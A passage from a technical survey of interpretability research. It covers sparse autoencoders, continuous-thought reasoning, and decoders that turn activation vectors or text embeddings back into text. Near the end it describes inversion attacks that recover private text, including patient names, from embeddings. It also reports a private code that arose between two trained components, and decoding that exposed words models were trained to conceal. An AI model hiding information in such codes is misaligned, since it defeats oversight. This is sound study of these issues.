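Inference and dictionary learning also affect each other during training. If the estimated values are wrong, the updates push the directions the wrong way. Replacing the encoder after training shows whether better inference improves decoding with the finished dictionary, but not whether it would have led to a better dictionary. Vafaii and colleagues found, in artificial data, that better inference during training can improve the dictionary. Their method, BeFOND, has no encoder and lets overlapping features suppress one another over repeated steps. When they removed this suppression,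 the learned dictionary got worse, especially when features overlapped more.

The second change concerns rare features. In ordinary gradient descent, the average update to a feature's direction is proportional to how often the feature is active, so the model learns a feature that occurs once in 10,000 inputs a hundred times more slowly than one that occurs once in 100. BeFOND's update approximately divides out this frequency.

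Vafaii and colleagues tested how well one can change a single attribute through the learned features without disturbing others, using Gemma-2-2B and 524,000 directions. BeFOND scored 0.83, and the best one-pass autoencoder with the same training data scored 0.75. A method that searched for each input, like BeFOND, but learned its dictionary with a standard optimiser scored 0.69. Extra search alone was therefore not enough to beat the one-pass autoencoder, which agrees with Barin-Pacela and colleagues' emphasis on the dictionary.

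### Whether the learned parts are the true ones

Many different dictionaries can produce the same activation vectors. If A is the matrix of representation vectors and M is any invertible matrix, then

Az = (AM)(M⁻¹z)

so the directions in AM fit the data just as well, with different feature values. Those values will usually not be sparse, and this is what can single out the original dictionary.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove how far sparsity determines the unknown directions. They assume that a true dictionary of m "atomic" features exists, that every activation vector is an exact sum of at most k of them, and that the feature values are never negative. The representation vectors must satisfy a one-sided form of restricted isometry, so that no sum of 2k of them nearly cancels. Every combination of k features must also occur, with sufficiently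 varied values.

Under these assumptions, any other well-behaved dictionary that reproduces all the vectors costs more:

- it can never manage with fewer than k active features per input;
- if it also has m directions, it needs more than k active features for some inputs;
- if it has fewer than m directions, it needs at least 2k for some inputs.

They illustrate this with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree", which saves a word each time. But someone with no word for "tree" needs two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk", to describe a tree standing alone. The proof pairs each true direction with its own direction in the rival dictionary, one that helps to build it. If the rival uses fewer than 2k directions per input, such a pairing always exists, so the rival must have at least m directions.

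The theorem assumes that such a dictionary exists, so it can't show that a language model has one. It also requires every combination of features to occur, which is far from true of real text. Other recovery theorems have strong conditions too. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) mentions one for SAEs that requires extremely sparse features whose representation vectors never have a positive dot product. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) says that researchers don't really know whether the dictionaries SAEs learn allow only one sparse explanation of each vector.

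#### The recovery principle

An SAE usually has fewer directions than there are features to find, and its reconstruction is only approximate. Peng and colleagues therefore prove a second result, the *recovery principle*. Suppose a dictionary with n directions may use k of them per input and comes within a constant factor of the lowest possible error. It then approximately recovers every true feature i whose frequency satisfies

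pᵢ ≥ C(pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + … + pₘ)

where the features are in order of frequency and C is a constant. The right-hand side is the total frequency of the features that don't fit. Common features thus come first, and a larger dictionary adds rarer ones. The result requires that no feature always occurs together with another, because nothing could then separate the two.

If the frequency of feature i falls as 1/i², the number of features that the theorem guarantees can be recovered grows only like √n, or about 100 for n = 10,000 directions if we ignore the constant. In simulations, a much larger share was recoverable.

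Three predictions follow, and Peng and colleagues tested them on two models that turn whole texts into vectors, one from Google's Gemini family and one based on Llama. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 directions and counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7.

The first prediction is that many features of a small SAE reappear in every larger one. About 70 per cent of the directions in SAEs of size 4,096 had a match in all five larger sizes, and common features were more likely to persist.

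According to the second, SAEs trained on different texts should share the features that are common in both. Between 26 and 59 per cent of directions matched. With principal components the share was at most 15 per cent and typically about 1 per cent, so similar data alone doesn't produce such matches with any method. (Principal components are an easy baseline to beat, though, since directions with similar variance rotate easily when the data change.)

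The third prediction concerns a well-known objection to SAEs called *feature splitting*.

#### Features that split

A small SAE may have one direction for "pet", while a larger one has directions for "dog" and "cat" and nothing that responds to pets in general. This seems to be evidence against the idea that an activation vector has a true set of parts, because the parts an SAE finds depend on the size of its dictionary.

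The sparsity penalty can cause splitting even if "pet" and "dog" are both true features. Suppose their representation vectors are orthogonal with length 1, and a text about a dog has the value 1 for both. Storing them separately uses two active features whose values add up to 2. A single feature whose direction is halfway between them can reconstruct the same activation vector with a value of √2 ≈ 1.41, and therefore with a lower penalty. A second merged feature does the same for cats, and the general "pet" feature disappears.

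Peng and colleagues predict that it comes back once the dictionary is large enough. They tested this with hierarchies of features, such as "starts with a" and "starts with ab", or a country and its cities. Average recovery was highest in the two largest SAEs at every level.

As the number of directions in the Gemini SAE increased, the general feature for the letter "a" detected fewer words and then recovered. With 512 directions, one feature detected between 88 and 100 per cent of the test words beginning with "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 directions, the most general "a" feature still detected all the "ah" words but only 24 to 39 per cent of the other three groups, which had their own merged directions. With 131,072 directions, a general feature again detected at least 93 per cent of each group, alongside separate features for the individual pairs of letters.

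The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs were allowed as many active features per input (k) as the largest. Splitting in this case seems to come mainly from setting k too low rather than from a lack of directions. This favors the theory, but it also means that the learned features depend on k, which researchers have to guess.

Even a perfect dictionary wouldn't uniquely determine the directions of nested features. If "dog" never occurs without "pet", one can subtract some of the "pet" direction from the "dog" direction and raise the value of "pet" to compensate. The sum stays the same and both features are active on exactly the same texts as before, so only the pattern of activity is well defined.

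#### Features that depend on the seed

A more direct challenge comes from Paulo and Belrose, who found that SAEs learn substantially different features from the same data when only the random starting point changes, according to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026).

Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of data instead. They trained SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and compared their features one by one with those of a reference SAE trained on 500 million activation vectors. With 5 million vectors, reconstruction was close to that of the reference, but only 2 per cent of the features matched strictly. With 50 million, 29 per cent did. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found a particular set of parts.

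These percentages look far worse than the 70 per cent that Peng and colleagues found, but the experiments differ in several ways. Peng and colleagues got 70 per cent by comparing only decoder directions, though they still found 60 to 66 per cent of features persisting when they matched them by how closely their activity correlated. The strict matches of Ghosh and colleagues also compare encoder directions. Text-embedding models may also be easier to decompose than the middle layers of a language model, which Peng and colleagues name as the natural next test. Even features that match may not be true ones, since similar autoencoders could make the same mistakes. About 11,000 features of the largest Gemini SAE had a counterpart with closely correlated activity in the largest Llama-based SAE, which eases this concern somewhat because those features, at least, aren't specific to one model.

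The recovery principle guarantees nothing for rare features, so we should expect some features to change with the training seed. Ghosh and colleagues also cite Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that such features contribute little to reconstruction or prediction and cluster in small subspaces that reappear across seeds. If two features share a plane and nothing in the data favours one pair of axes, separate training runs can produce different axes that describe the plane equally well. The plane may then be a real part of the activation vector, even though the individual directions are arbitrary.

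## Reasoning vectors that hold several candidates at once

So far, all the parts of a sum have been true of the input together, as when a text mentions a cat and sounds happy. A sum could also hold alternatives, such as several possible next steps in an argument, only one of which leads to the answer. Language models usually reason by writing out intermediate steps, a *chain of thought*, and each token they write commits them to one continuation. A model that passed a vector to its next step instead of a token might keep several continuations open.

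Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) built such a model, *Coconut* (for "chain of continuous thought"), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. An ordinary language model turns its last activation vector into a probability for each token, picks a token, and uses that token's embedding as the next input. Coconut instead feeds the activation vector itself back as the next input. Each vector it feeds back is a *continuous thought*.

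Training starts from written solutions. At stage k, continuous thoughts replace the first k written steps, and the training loss covers only the remaining text. A thought therefore doesn't have to encode the step it replaces, as long as it helps predict the remaining text.

The main test was ProsQA, a set of puzzles about invented concepts. From facts like "Every terpus is a brimpus", the model must work out whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus, which means finding a path through a graph of about 23 nodes. GPT-2 trained with Coconut got 97.0 per cent right, against 77.5 per cent with written reasoning. On grade-school maths problems, Coconut did worse than written reasoning, at 34.1 per cent against 42.9.

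To see what the thoughts held, Hao and colleagues made the model switch to words early and calculated how likely it was to name each concept next. In one puzzle, four concepts followed directly from "Alex". After one thought, the most likely of them was "lempus", with a probability of only 0.33. After two thoughts, "rorpus" had a probability of 0.87, although it follows from "grimpus", not "lempus". Hao and colleagues interpret this as *breadth-first search*, which explores all branches of a graph one step at a time. For a maths problem, they decoded the first thought directly into tokens and found intermediate values of the calculation.

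### A graph search written as a sum

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, proved that a transformer with two layers can carry out this kind of search. The input lists the edges of a directed graph, a starting node and two possible destinations, exactly one of which is reachable. After c steps, the thought is

t = (sum of uᵥ over all nodes v in V) / √|V|

where V is the set of nodes reachable within c steps, |V| is their number, and uᵥ is the embedding of node v. The embeddings are orthogonal and have length 1, so dividing by √|V| gives the thought length 1 too. (The "superposition" in the title means summing. The construction has enough dimensions for every token, so the nodes don't interfere.)

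Slightly simplified, each step works as follows:

1. The first layer gives every edge a vector that holds copies of its source and target in separate sets of dimensions.
2. The second layer takes the dot product of the thought with each edge's source. Edges whose source is in the sum get nearly all the attention, and the layer adds their targets to the thought.
3. A filter reads every node with a dot product, sets readings above a small threshold to 1 and the rest to 0, and rebuilds the sum with length 1.

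An example graph has six nodes and the edges A→B, A→C, B→D, C→D, C→E and F→E, and the task is to decide whether A leads to E or to F. The table gives the dot product of the thought with each node's embedding.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Step 1, after attention | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Step 1, after the filter | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
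| Step 2, after attention | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Step 2, after the filter | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |

In step 1, the two edges that start at A share the attention equally. In step 2, five edges start at nodes in the sum, and each gets 0.2. Two of them point to D, so D receives 0.4. The filter then makes the weights equal. The final reading is 0.45 for E and 0 for F, so the answer is E. A model that writes one node at a time would have to choose between B and C at the first step, and B leads only to D.

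The vector holds a set of nodes but not the paths to them. After step 2, it doesn't record whether the search reached D through B or through C.

The theorem states that one fixed set of weights solves every graph up to a maximum size, provided the number of continuous thoughts exceeds the graph's diameter (the longest distance between two nodes). The best known guarantee for transformers that have a fixed number of layers and write out their steps needs on the order of n² steps for n nodes. Zhu and colleagues leave open whether written reasoning needs more steps than continuous thoughts.

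### Whether training finds the search

Zhu and colleagues then trained a two-layer model with 768 dimensions from scratch on ProsQA puzzles that take three or four steps. With Coconut, it solved nearly all of them. With written reasoning, the same architecture solved about 75 per cent and a 12-layer model solved 83 per cent. Guessing would solve 50 per cent.

The trained model resembled the construction, especially at the start. At the first step, edges from reachable nodes received an average attention of 2.12, summed over heads, while other edges received 0.04. By the fourth step these averages were 0.29 and 0.12, but edges on the solution path received 2.23. The dot products of thoughts with node embeddings were also highest for nodes on the solution path. Later thoughts therefore seem closer to representing one route than to an even sum.

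*Emergence of Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) uses a simplified version of the model to explain why training on a single correct path still gives weight to other paths. Let μ be the strength with which a thought attends to edges that leave its nodes. In the example, D has two such edges and E has one, so their scores are roughly 2μ and μ. The *softmax*, which makes probabilities proportional to e raised to each score, favours D by a factor of e^μ. This factor is 2.7 when μ = 1, but 148 when μ = 5, which is enough to drop E almost entirely. Earlier analyses of transformers without continuous thoughts found that such strengths keep growing during training. With continuous thoughts, μ first rises and then stays bounded under mild conditions, so several nodes keep comparable weights.

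### What a spread-out distribution can mean

Most tests of larger models decode a thought into token probabilities. If nodes B and C each get 0.5, the thought may hold both nodes for the next step to follow, or it may represent uncertainty about which single node comes next. Training on next-token prediction rewards the same probabilities in both cases.

In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) define reasoning in superposition as having an activation vector that encodes a distribution over several continuations. Any language model that is unsure of its next word meets this definition. They acknowledge that a mixture of "(" and "{" reflects uncertainty about syntax and doesn't explore two lines of reasoning.

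The working list and the uncertain prediction could be the same vector, because b + c gives B and C equal scores. They differ in what the network does next. To test this in the graph example, one could subtract c from the first thought. If the next step uses that thought, E should disappear from the second thought, but D should stay because B also leads to D. If the network instead recalculates from the question, both D and E should stay.

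A sharply peaked distribution is also ambiguous, because the vector behind it may hold one candidate or several. With orthogonal embeddings b and c of length 1, the vector 10b + 5c gives scores of 10 and 5. The softmax turns these into 99.3 and 0.7 per cent, but the vector's dot products with b and c still recover both candidates.

### Mixing token embeddings without training

*Soft Thinking*, a method for language models that have had no special training, feeds in the probability-weighted average of the token embeddings at each reasoning step. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, tested it on QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, over nearly a million steps of competition maths. They compared the model's next-token probabilities after the mixture with those after each of the two most likely tokens alone. The probabilities after the mixture were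 almost the same as those after the most likely token, and often completely different from those after the second.

This could be because there was so little mixing. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found that the mixtures in QwQ-32B had an average entropy of 0.18 nats, which corresponds to a 96-to-4 split between two tokens. But Wu and colleagues also mixed pairs of tokens 60 to 40 by hand. They decoded each layer with the *logit lens*, which converts an intermediate activation vector into token probabilities as if it came from the last layer. Continuations of both tokens appeared in the first two or three layers, but then the second token's continuations faded.

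In *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, Backour (2026) mixed words with known weights, such as half "blood", a quarter "grass" and a quarter "sky", and asked the model what colour the mixture was. The model gave "red" a probability of 99.5 per cent. A softmax can exaggerate small differences, so Backour also measured where the activation vector of a two-word mixture lies on the line between the vectors of the two pure words. A score of 1 means the position matches the mixing weight, and 0 means the vector jumps from one end to the other at the halfway point.

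In the last layer, Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.33, while copies of it with random weights averaged 0.73. For the 27-billion-parameter version, the scores were 0.13 and 0.61. Some of the distortion therefore comes from the architecture, but training adds a lot, and the distortion is worse in the larger models.

Backour shows that even a network that preserved mixtures perfectly would lose them by repeatedly turning scores into probabilities and feeding these back. Let u be the balance between two candidates, from −1 (all B) to 1 (all A). Each step changes it to

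tanh((q + Lu)/2)

where L measures how differently the two candidates rank the possible continuations, and q is the preference they share. With q = 0 and L = 4, a mixture of 55 to 45 becomes 60 to 40, then 69 to 31, 82 to 18 and 93 to 7. With L = 1, every mixture drifts towards 50 to 50, which erases the original weights. The change happens at L = 2, and in both model families that Backour tested, L was mostly above it. Coconut avoids this particular problem because it never converts its thoughts into probabilities.

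### Fine-tuned models that bypass their thoughts

If a model searches in its thoughts, removing those thoughts should worsen its performance. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested this on ProsQA. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues (2026) tested it on ProsQA and maths problems. All the models in the table use Coconut.

| Model | Task | Accuracy with thoughts | Without | Source |
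|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | ProsQA | 99.0% | 99.0% | Rizvi-Martel and colleagues |
| SmolLM2-135M, fine-tuned | ProsQA | 93.3% | 92.3% | Rizvi-Martel and colleagues |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | ProsQA | 98.0% | 97.8% | Aswal and colleagues |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | Maths | 35.7% | 7.7% | Aswal and colleagues |
| 2 layers, from scratch | Simplified ProsQA | 94.5% | 13.8% | Rizvi-Martel and colleagues |
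| 12 layers, from scratch | Simplified ProsQA | 91.2% | 34.1% | Rizvi-Martel and colleagues |

The fine-tuned models hardly need their thoughts for ProsQA. When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues decoded GPT-2's thoughts into token probabilities, the final answer dominated from the first step. The model seems to find the answer in a single pass over the question and keep it through the later steps.

A control in the original Coconut paper had already suggested this. Hao and colleagues kept the same training stages but replaced the continuous thoughts with a fixed "pause" token, which feeds nothing back. Accuracy on ProsQA was 96.6 per cent, almost the same as Coconut's 97.0. Aswal and colleagues trained a similar control, and it also reproduced the search-like pattern, in which the probability of the correct node rises and the spread falls. They add that most of the probability on candidates went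 to nodes that lead to the answer, whereas a real search would have to hold wrong candidates as well.

Damaging the thoughts has little effect on these puzzles either. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, added noise much larger than the thoughts themselves to a Llama model with a billion parameters. Its accuracy on ProsQA stayed at 99.4 per cent, while the same treatment of written reasoning reduced accuracy from 90.6 to 0.4 per cent. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, swapped thoughts between multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Llama 3 8B went from 60.9 to 61.0 per cent with Coconut and from 62.8 to 43.4 with written reasoning. (Knowledge questions need little search, so this experiment says more about shortcuts than about stored candidates.)

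The shortcut may develop during training. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) reports that a measure of how strongly Coconut's answers respond to its thoughts fell by 42 percentage points over two training stages, while accuracy rose.

Models trained from scratch provide the best evidence for stored candidates. The correct next node had the highest probability in their thoughts, but its wrong neighbours also had a good deal. Removing the thoughts cut accuracy sharply, to 13.8 per cent. The size of that drop is hard to interpret because guessing between the two destinations would give 50 per cent. Training taught these models to name the i-th node on the path after i thoughts, so with no thoughts they may often name a node that isn't one of the destinations.

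Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also found that width matters more than depth. Among models with about 15 million parameters, one with two layers and 768 dimensions reached 96 per cent, while one with 12 layers and 320 dimensions reached 72 per cent and barely used its thoughts. A shortage of directions is unlikely to explain this, because even the narrower model had 320 dimensions for a vocabulary of only 40 tokens.

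### Candidates in arithmetic

Maths problems are a more useful test for fine-tuned models because the thoughts do affect the answers there. Cui and colleagues used the model itself as the decoder. They let a GPT-2 version of Coconut produce some thoughts, sampled the rest of the solution 100 times, and counted the different next steps. For comparison, they replaced the thoughts with written steps.

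| | 1 thought | 1 written step | 5 thoughts | 5 written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different next steps | 18.8 | 3.7 | 15.8 | 1.3 |
| Correct answer among the 100 | 82% | 62% | 69% | 44% |
| Most common answer correct | 44% | 44% | 39% | 44% |

Thoughts leave more options open than written steps do. But in a breadth-first search the number of candidates should grow with depth, and here it rose slightly after the second thought and then fell. A vague vector could also produce varied samples without storing any particular candidate, which would fit the finding that the most common answer did not improve. Aswal and colleagues used the logit lens to decode thoughts on maths problems and seldom found two different intermediate values in the same thought.

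Some results are more favourable. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied Coconut and CODI, a method that trains thoughts to match the activation vectors of a model that writes out its reasoning. They found that the output could favour one answer before the thoughts had settled on it. *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (2025) describes a model whose thoughts supported an average of three or four solution paths on maths problems with several known solutions. However, different solutions to one problem can share intermediate values, so thoughts that support several paths don't necessarily hold several separate candidates.

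In controlled experiments, Suleymanzade and colleagues found no benefit from training Coconut or CODI on more than one valid solution per problem (*Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning*, 2026). Such training might be expected to help if reasoning vectors could easily hold several paths, so the result is indirect evidence that they can't. But the training method might fail to exploit the extra solutions even if the vectors had room for them.

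## Decoders that turn a vector back into text

Most experiments on continuous thoughts turned a vector into probabilities for single tokens, and a probe scores one property that the researcher chose in advance. Other decoders produce whole sentences. These sentences could describe parts of the sum that nobody thought to test for, but they can also leave parts out or include ones that aren't there.

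### Recovering a text from its embedding

Many search systems turn each document into a single vector, a *text embedding*, and find related documents by comparing these vectors. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, recovered short texts word for word from such vectors. Their method, Vec2Text, guesses and corrects:

1. A language model takes the embedding and writes a first guess.
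2. The embedding model turns the guess into a vector.
3. A second language model receives both vectors, their difference and the guess, and writes a better guess.

Steps 2 and 3 then repeat. The table gives results for 32-token passages from Wikipedia, with embeddings of 768 dimensions.

| Decoder | Word overlap with the original | Passages recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| First guess only | 67% | 0% |
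| 1 correction | 80% | 0% |
| 50 corrections | 97% | 40.6% |
| 50 corrections, keeping several candidates at each step | 99% | 92.0% |

Every row uses the same kind of vector, so the difference between 0 and 92 per cent comes entirely from the decoder. A plain sum of word embeddings doesn't preserve word order, so it couldn't have produced the result in the last row. These embeddings must therefore encode order somehow.

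Longer texts were harder to recover. With an embedding model from OpenAI, the best decoder recovered 61 per cent of 32-token passages exactly, but only 8 per cent of passages that averaged 81 tokens. It still recovered most of the words in the longer passages, with a word overlap of 84 per cent.

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, applied the same method to newer embedding models. With texts of 60 to 80 characters and one of OpenAI's later models, they recovered 24.5 per cent of general instructions exactly and 47.4 per cent of instructions about health. These figures aren't comparable with the 92 per cent, because they allowed only five corrections and kept one candidate at each step. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes a later attack, Zero2Text, that needs no training beforehand. An ordinary language model proposes sentences, and the attacker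 keeps those whose embeddings best match the target vector.

The decoder's ability to predict likely text contributes to all these results. Elaasar and Lopes suspect that stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of" helped with the health instructions. Names are harder to guess. Morris and colleagues tested clinical notes in which invented names had replaced the patients' real ones, and recovered 89 per cent of the full names. The first guess recovered only 11 per cent, so most of this information must have come from comparing vectors.

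Nikolaou and colleagues prove that different prompts almost surely produce different activation vectors in a language model, even at the last token alone, so that one vector identifies the whole prompt. Their algorithm, however, needs the vectors at all positions. It recovers the prompt one token at a time, trying every token in the vocabulary until the vector at that position matches. They leave an efficient method that uses only the last vector to future work.

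### Packing a passage into one vector

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, searched for a vector that would make a language model reproduce a given passage, instead of computing one with an embedding model. They placed one vector in front of the text, kept the model's weights fixed, and adjusted only the vector's entries until the model predicted the passage as well as possible. Each passage needed its own search. Llama-3.1-8B, whose vectors have 4,096 dimensions, reproduced passages of up to 1,568 tokens with at least 99 per cent accuracy.

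The model could have predicted some of those tokens without the vector, so Kuratov and colleagues use two measures of what the vector adds. The *token gain* is the number of correct predictions with the vector minus the number without it. The *information gain* is the number of bits the vector supplies, added up over the passage. If the model alone gives the next token a probability of 1/2 and the vector raises this to almost 1, the vector has supplied about 1 bit, or about 10 bits if the probability started at 1/1,024.

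| Text | Longest passage | Token gain | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old books | 1,568 tokens | 1,094 | 4,866 bits |
| Fan fiction newer than the model | 1,568 tokens | 1,072 | 4,769 bits |
| Random words | 792 tokens | 623 | 4,541 bits |

The longest passage of random words is only half as long as the others but contains nearly the same number of bits. A vector for this model therefore seems to have a roughly fixed capacity in bits, and predictable text uses less of it per token. The capacity is about 1.2 bits per dimension, similar to what the best decoders got from sums of random codes. At 16 bits per entry, the vector could in theory hold 65,536 bits, so the model can use only about 7 per cent of them.

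The 99 per cent accuracy also overstates how well the model can reproduce the text on its own, because the test supplied the true preceding tokens at every step. When a model writes freely, one early mistake can spoil everything after it. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) repeated the 1,568-token experiment in *Progressive Cramming*. The model got 99.96 per cent of tokens right with the true text supplied, but only 40 per cent on average when writing freely. They then lengthened the passage one token at a time, adding the next token only once the model had reproduced everything so far without error. With this method, the model reproduced an average of 1,438 tokens when writing freely.

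Even that number depends partly on how the search is done. When Tarasov and colleagues restricted the search to a smaller set of directions, which made it more stable, the average rose to 1,697 tokens for Llama and from 335 to 957 for a smaller model, SmolLM2. The number also depends on the decoder. With only the first layer of Llama, briefly retrained to work alone, the average was 97 tokens, and with the first four layers it was 400.

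#### Capacity and ordinary content

These experiments show that suitable vectors exist, but not that a model ever produces them while it reads, because the search can pick points that no text would lead to. Vectors that a network produces itself do much worse. *500xCompressor* trains an encoder to compress text into a few tokens. According to *Memory Tokens* (2025), its single-token version reached a word-overlap score of about 0.6 on passages of roughly 200 tokens, whereas an optimised vector reproduced similar passages perfectly.

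The optimised vectors also behave unlike ordinary representations of a passage. Tarasov and colleagues found that equally good vectors for the same passage can be nearly orthogonal, so the passage has no single direction. They also placed the vector before the passage it encodes and asked Llama to choose the right continuation from four options. Llama was right 41 per cent of the time with the vector and 62 per cent without it. Hiding the vector from the first several layers restored the accuracy, but the model could no longer reconstruct the passage. The vector thus works more like a set of controls that force particular outputs than a summary the model can reason from.

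### Describing an activation vector in words

For an ordinary activation vector, we don't know in advance what the correct text would be. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this problem by checking the text against the vector. Their *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) has two parts, both of which start as copies of the language model under study:

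- the *verbaliser* receives an activation vector in place of a token's embedding and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens;
- the *reconstructor* reads only the description and tries to rebuild the vector.

Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that let the reconstructor rebuild the vector accurately, and it improves the reconstructor at the same time. This goal doesn't require readable text, and in some early runs the descriptions became garbled while the reconstructions got better. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both parts on summaries of the source text written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, and then penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far from that style.

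They measure success by the *fraction of variance explained*,

1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean vector)

which is 0 for a reconstructor that always returns the mean vector and 1 for a perfect one. It was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage and 0.6 to 0.8 after full training. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, it rose from 0.38 to 0.71.

How many of the parts does a score like 0.7 represent? It depends on their sizes. In an earlier example, 20 nearly orthogonal codes were active, one with the value 10 and the others with the value 1. The squared length of the sum is about 100 + 19 = 119, so a description that conveys only the strong part can already account for 84 per cent of it while omitting 19 parts out of 20. (The method also scales every vector to length 1 first, so a total that the model stores only in the length can't reach the text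 at all.)

### Invented details and private codes

The descriptions often contain false statements. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were true more often than statements about specific details, and that statements recurring at neighbouring tokens were more reliable. The rate of false statements stayed roughly constant during training, even as the reconstructions improved.

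On average, deleting a true statement harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, as expected, since false statements shouldn't help the reconstructor rebuild the vector. But the difference was too noisy to judge whether any single statement was true.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, examined this weakness in an NLA that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had released for the model Qwen-2.5-7B. Changing one specific detail in a description to a false alternative made the reconstruction worse for only about 2 per cent of the 1,517 details tested. This is a lower bound, because the method detected a topic known to be in the vector only 28 per cent of the time. Correcting for that would raise the figure to perhaps 8 per cent. Replacing all the content words with filler reduced the reconstruction score from 0.84 to 0.04. The score therefore seems to depend on the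 description's overall gist.

Dingeto concludes that most of the specific details are missing from the vector, because linear probes recovered them poorly too. This conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. In arithmetic prompts, a more sensitive test found digits that ordinary probes missed, and the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues implies that the details are present in some form.

A false word can also carry correct information. In another experiment, Dingeto trained small NLAs on artificial stories with known contents. One story was about Mia, a forest and a compass, but the description put Mia at a market with a mirror. The reconstruction was still excellent, and it got worse when Dingeto changed "mirror" to another object. Training had apparently produced a private code between the verbaliser and the reconstructor, in which the wrong word conveyed something useful. Such codes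 appeared in all five ordinary training runs. With a separately trained reconstructor, the share of these coded details that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89 per cent to 8–23 per cent.

Larger NLAs show little sign of such codes. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reworded descriptions, reordered their paragraphs or translated them into French, the reconstruction score fell only slightly. It should have fallen much more if the descriptions held a code that relied on arbitrary word choices.

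### Vectors with several known parts

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave NLAs vectors whose composition they knew. They used word analogies, such as man is to king as woman is to queen, and computed

x = king + woman − man

from the activation vectors for the three words. The verbaliser had never seen a sum of this kind in training. The test used about 30,000 analogies and NLAs for four models.

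| Word | Share of descriptions that name it |
|---|---|
| The answer (queen) | 80–87% |
| The second added word (woman) | 45–78% |
| The first added word (king) | 27–34% |
| The subtracted word (man) | almost none |

The answer appeared in the descriptions more often than either of the words that went into the sum. Its association with "woman" alone doesn't explain this, because for analogies in which the vector for "woman" never led the verbaliser to mention the answer, the combined vector still did so 77 to 82 per cent of the time.

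A decoder that leaves out "king" has not necessarily lost a part, because what counts as a part depends on the dictionary. Suppose the vector for "king" is royal + male, "woman" is female + person, and "man" is male + person. Then "king" − "man" + "woman" is royal + female, which is "queen", and neither "king" nor "woman" is a constituent of the result. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the decoder responds to the sum as a whole, but weaker evidence about how many separate parts it can list.

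Subtracting one vector from another can also isolate a part. Blasi Núñez and colleagues took models that other researchers had trained to conceal a word, and subtracted the original model's vector from the retrained model's vector for the same prompt. Descriptions of the difference revealed the word for most of these models.

Another difficulty is that many concepts take more than one token. A decoder that scores single tokens may report "black" when the vector represents a black hole. Adding the directions for "black" and "hole" doesn't solve this, because "hole black" has the same sum, as Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, point out. Their method, Concept Lens, works in two stages:

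1. It takes the highest-scoring single tokens and asks the model to complete each one into a full phrase, with the original prompt as context.
2. It puts each phrase into a fixed, unrelated prompt, uses the resulting activation vectors to derive a direction for the phrase, and measures how well that direction agrees with the original vector.

Gong and colleagues tested it on 2,400 prompts that require an unstated intermediate concept. For example, one prompt describes an object whose gravity traps light and asks what its boundary is called. The model has to identify the object as a black hole before it answers "event horizon". Averaged over five models, the correct concept was among the top ten candidates for 36.6 or 54.5 per cent of the prompts, depending on which method scored the single tokens. The figure for an earlier method with a fixed list of phrases was 21.7 per cent.

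Most failures happened in the first stage. When Gong and colleagues added the correct phrase to the list of candidates, it reached the top ten for 80 to 99 per cent of the prompts, depending on the model and method, compared with 23 to 62 per cent when they didn't add it. Checking whether a vector matches a particular concept is evidently much easier than coming up with the concept.

### What an omission shows

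Dingeto's experiment with Pythia-160M, a small open language model, provides the best measurements of how much we can conclude when a description doesn't mention something. Dingeto continued training one copy of the model so that linear probes could read from its activation vectors which of 64 common words had occurred in the last 64 tokens. A control copy had no such training. Dingeto then trained a separate NLA for each copy, starting with correct descriptions, and checked the words each NLA stated at 400 positions.

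| | Control | Trained to keep the words readable |
|---|---|---|
| Words stated | 406 | 252 |
| Share of stated words that were true | 0.06 | 0.44 |
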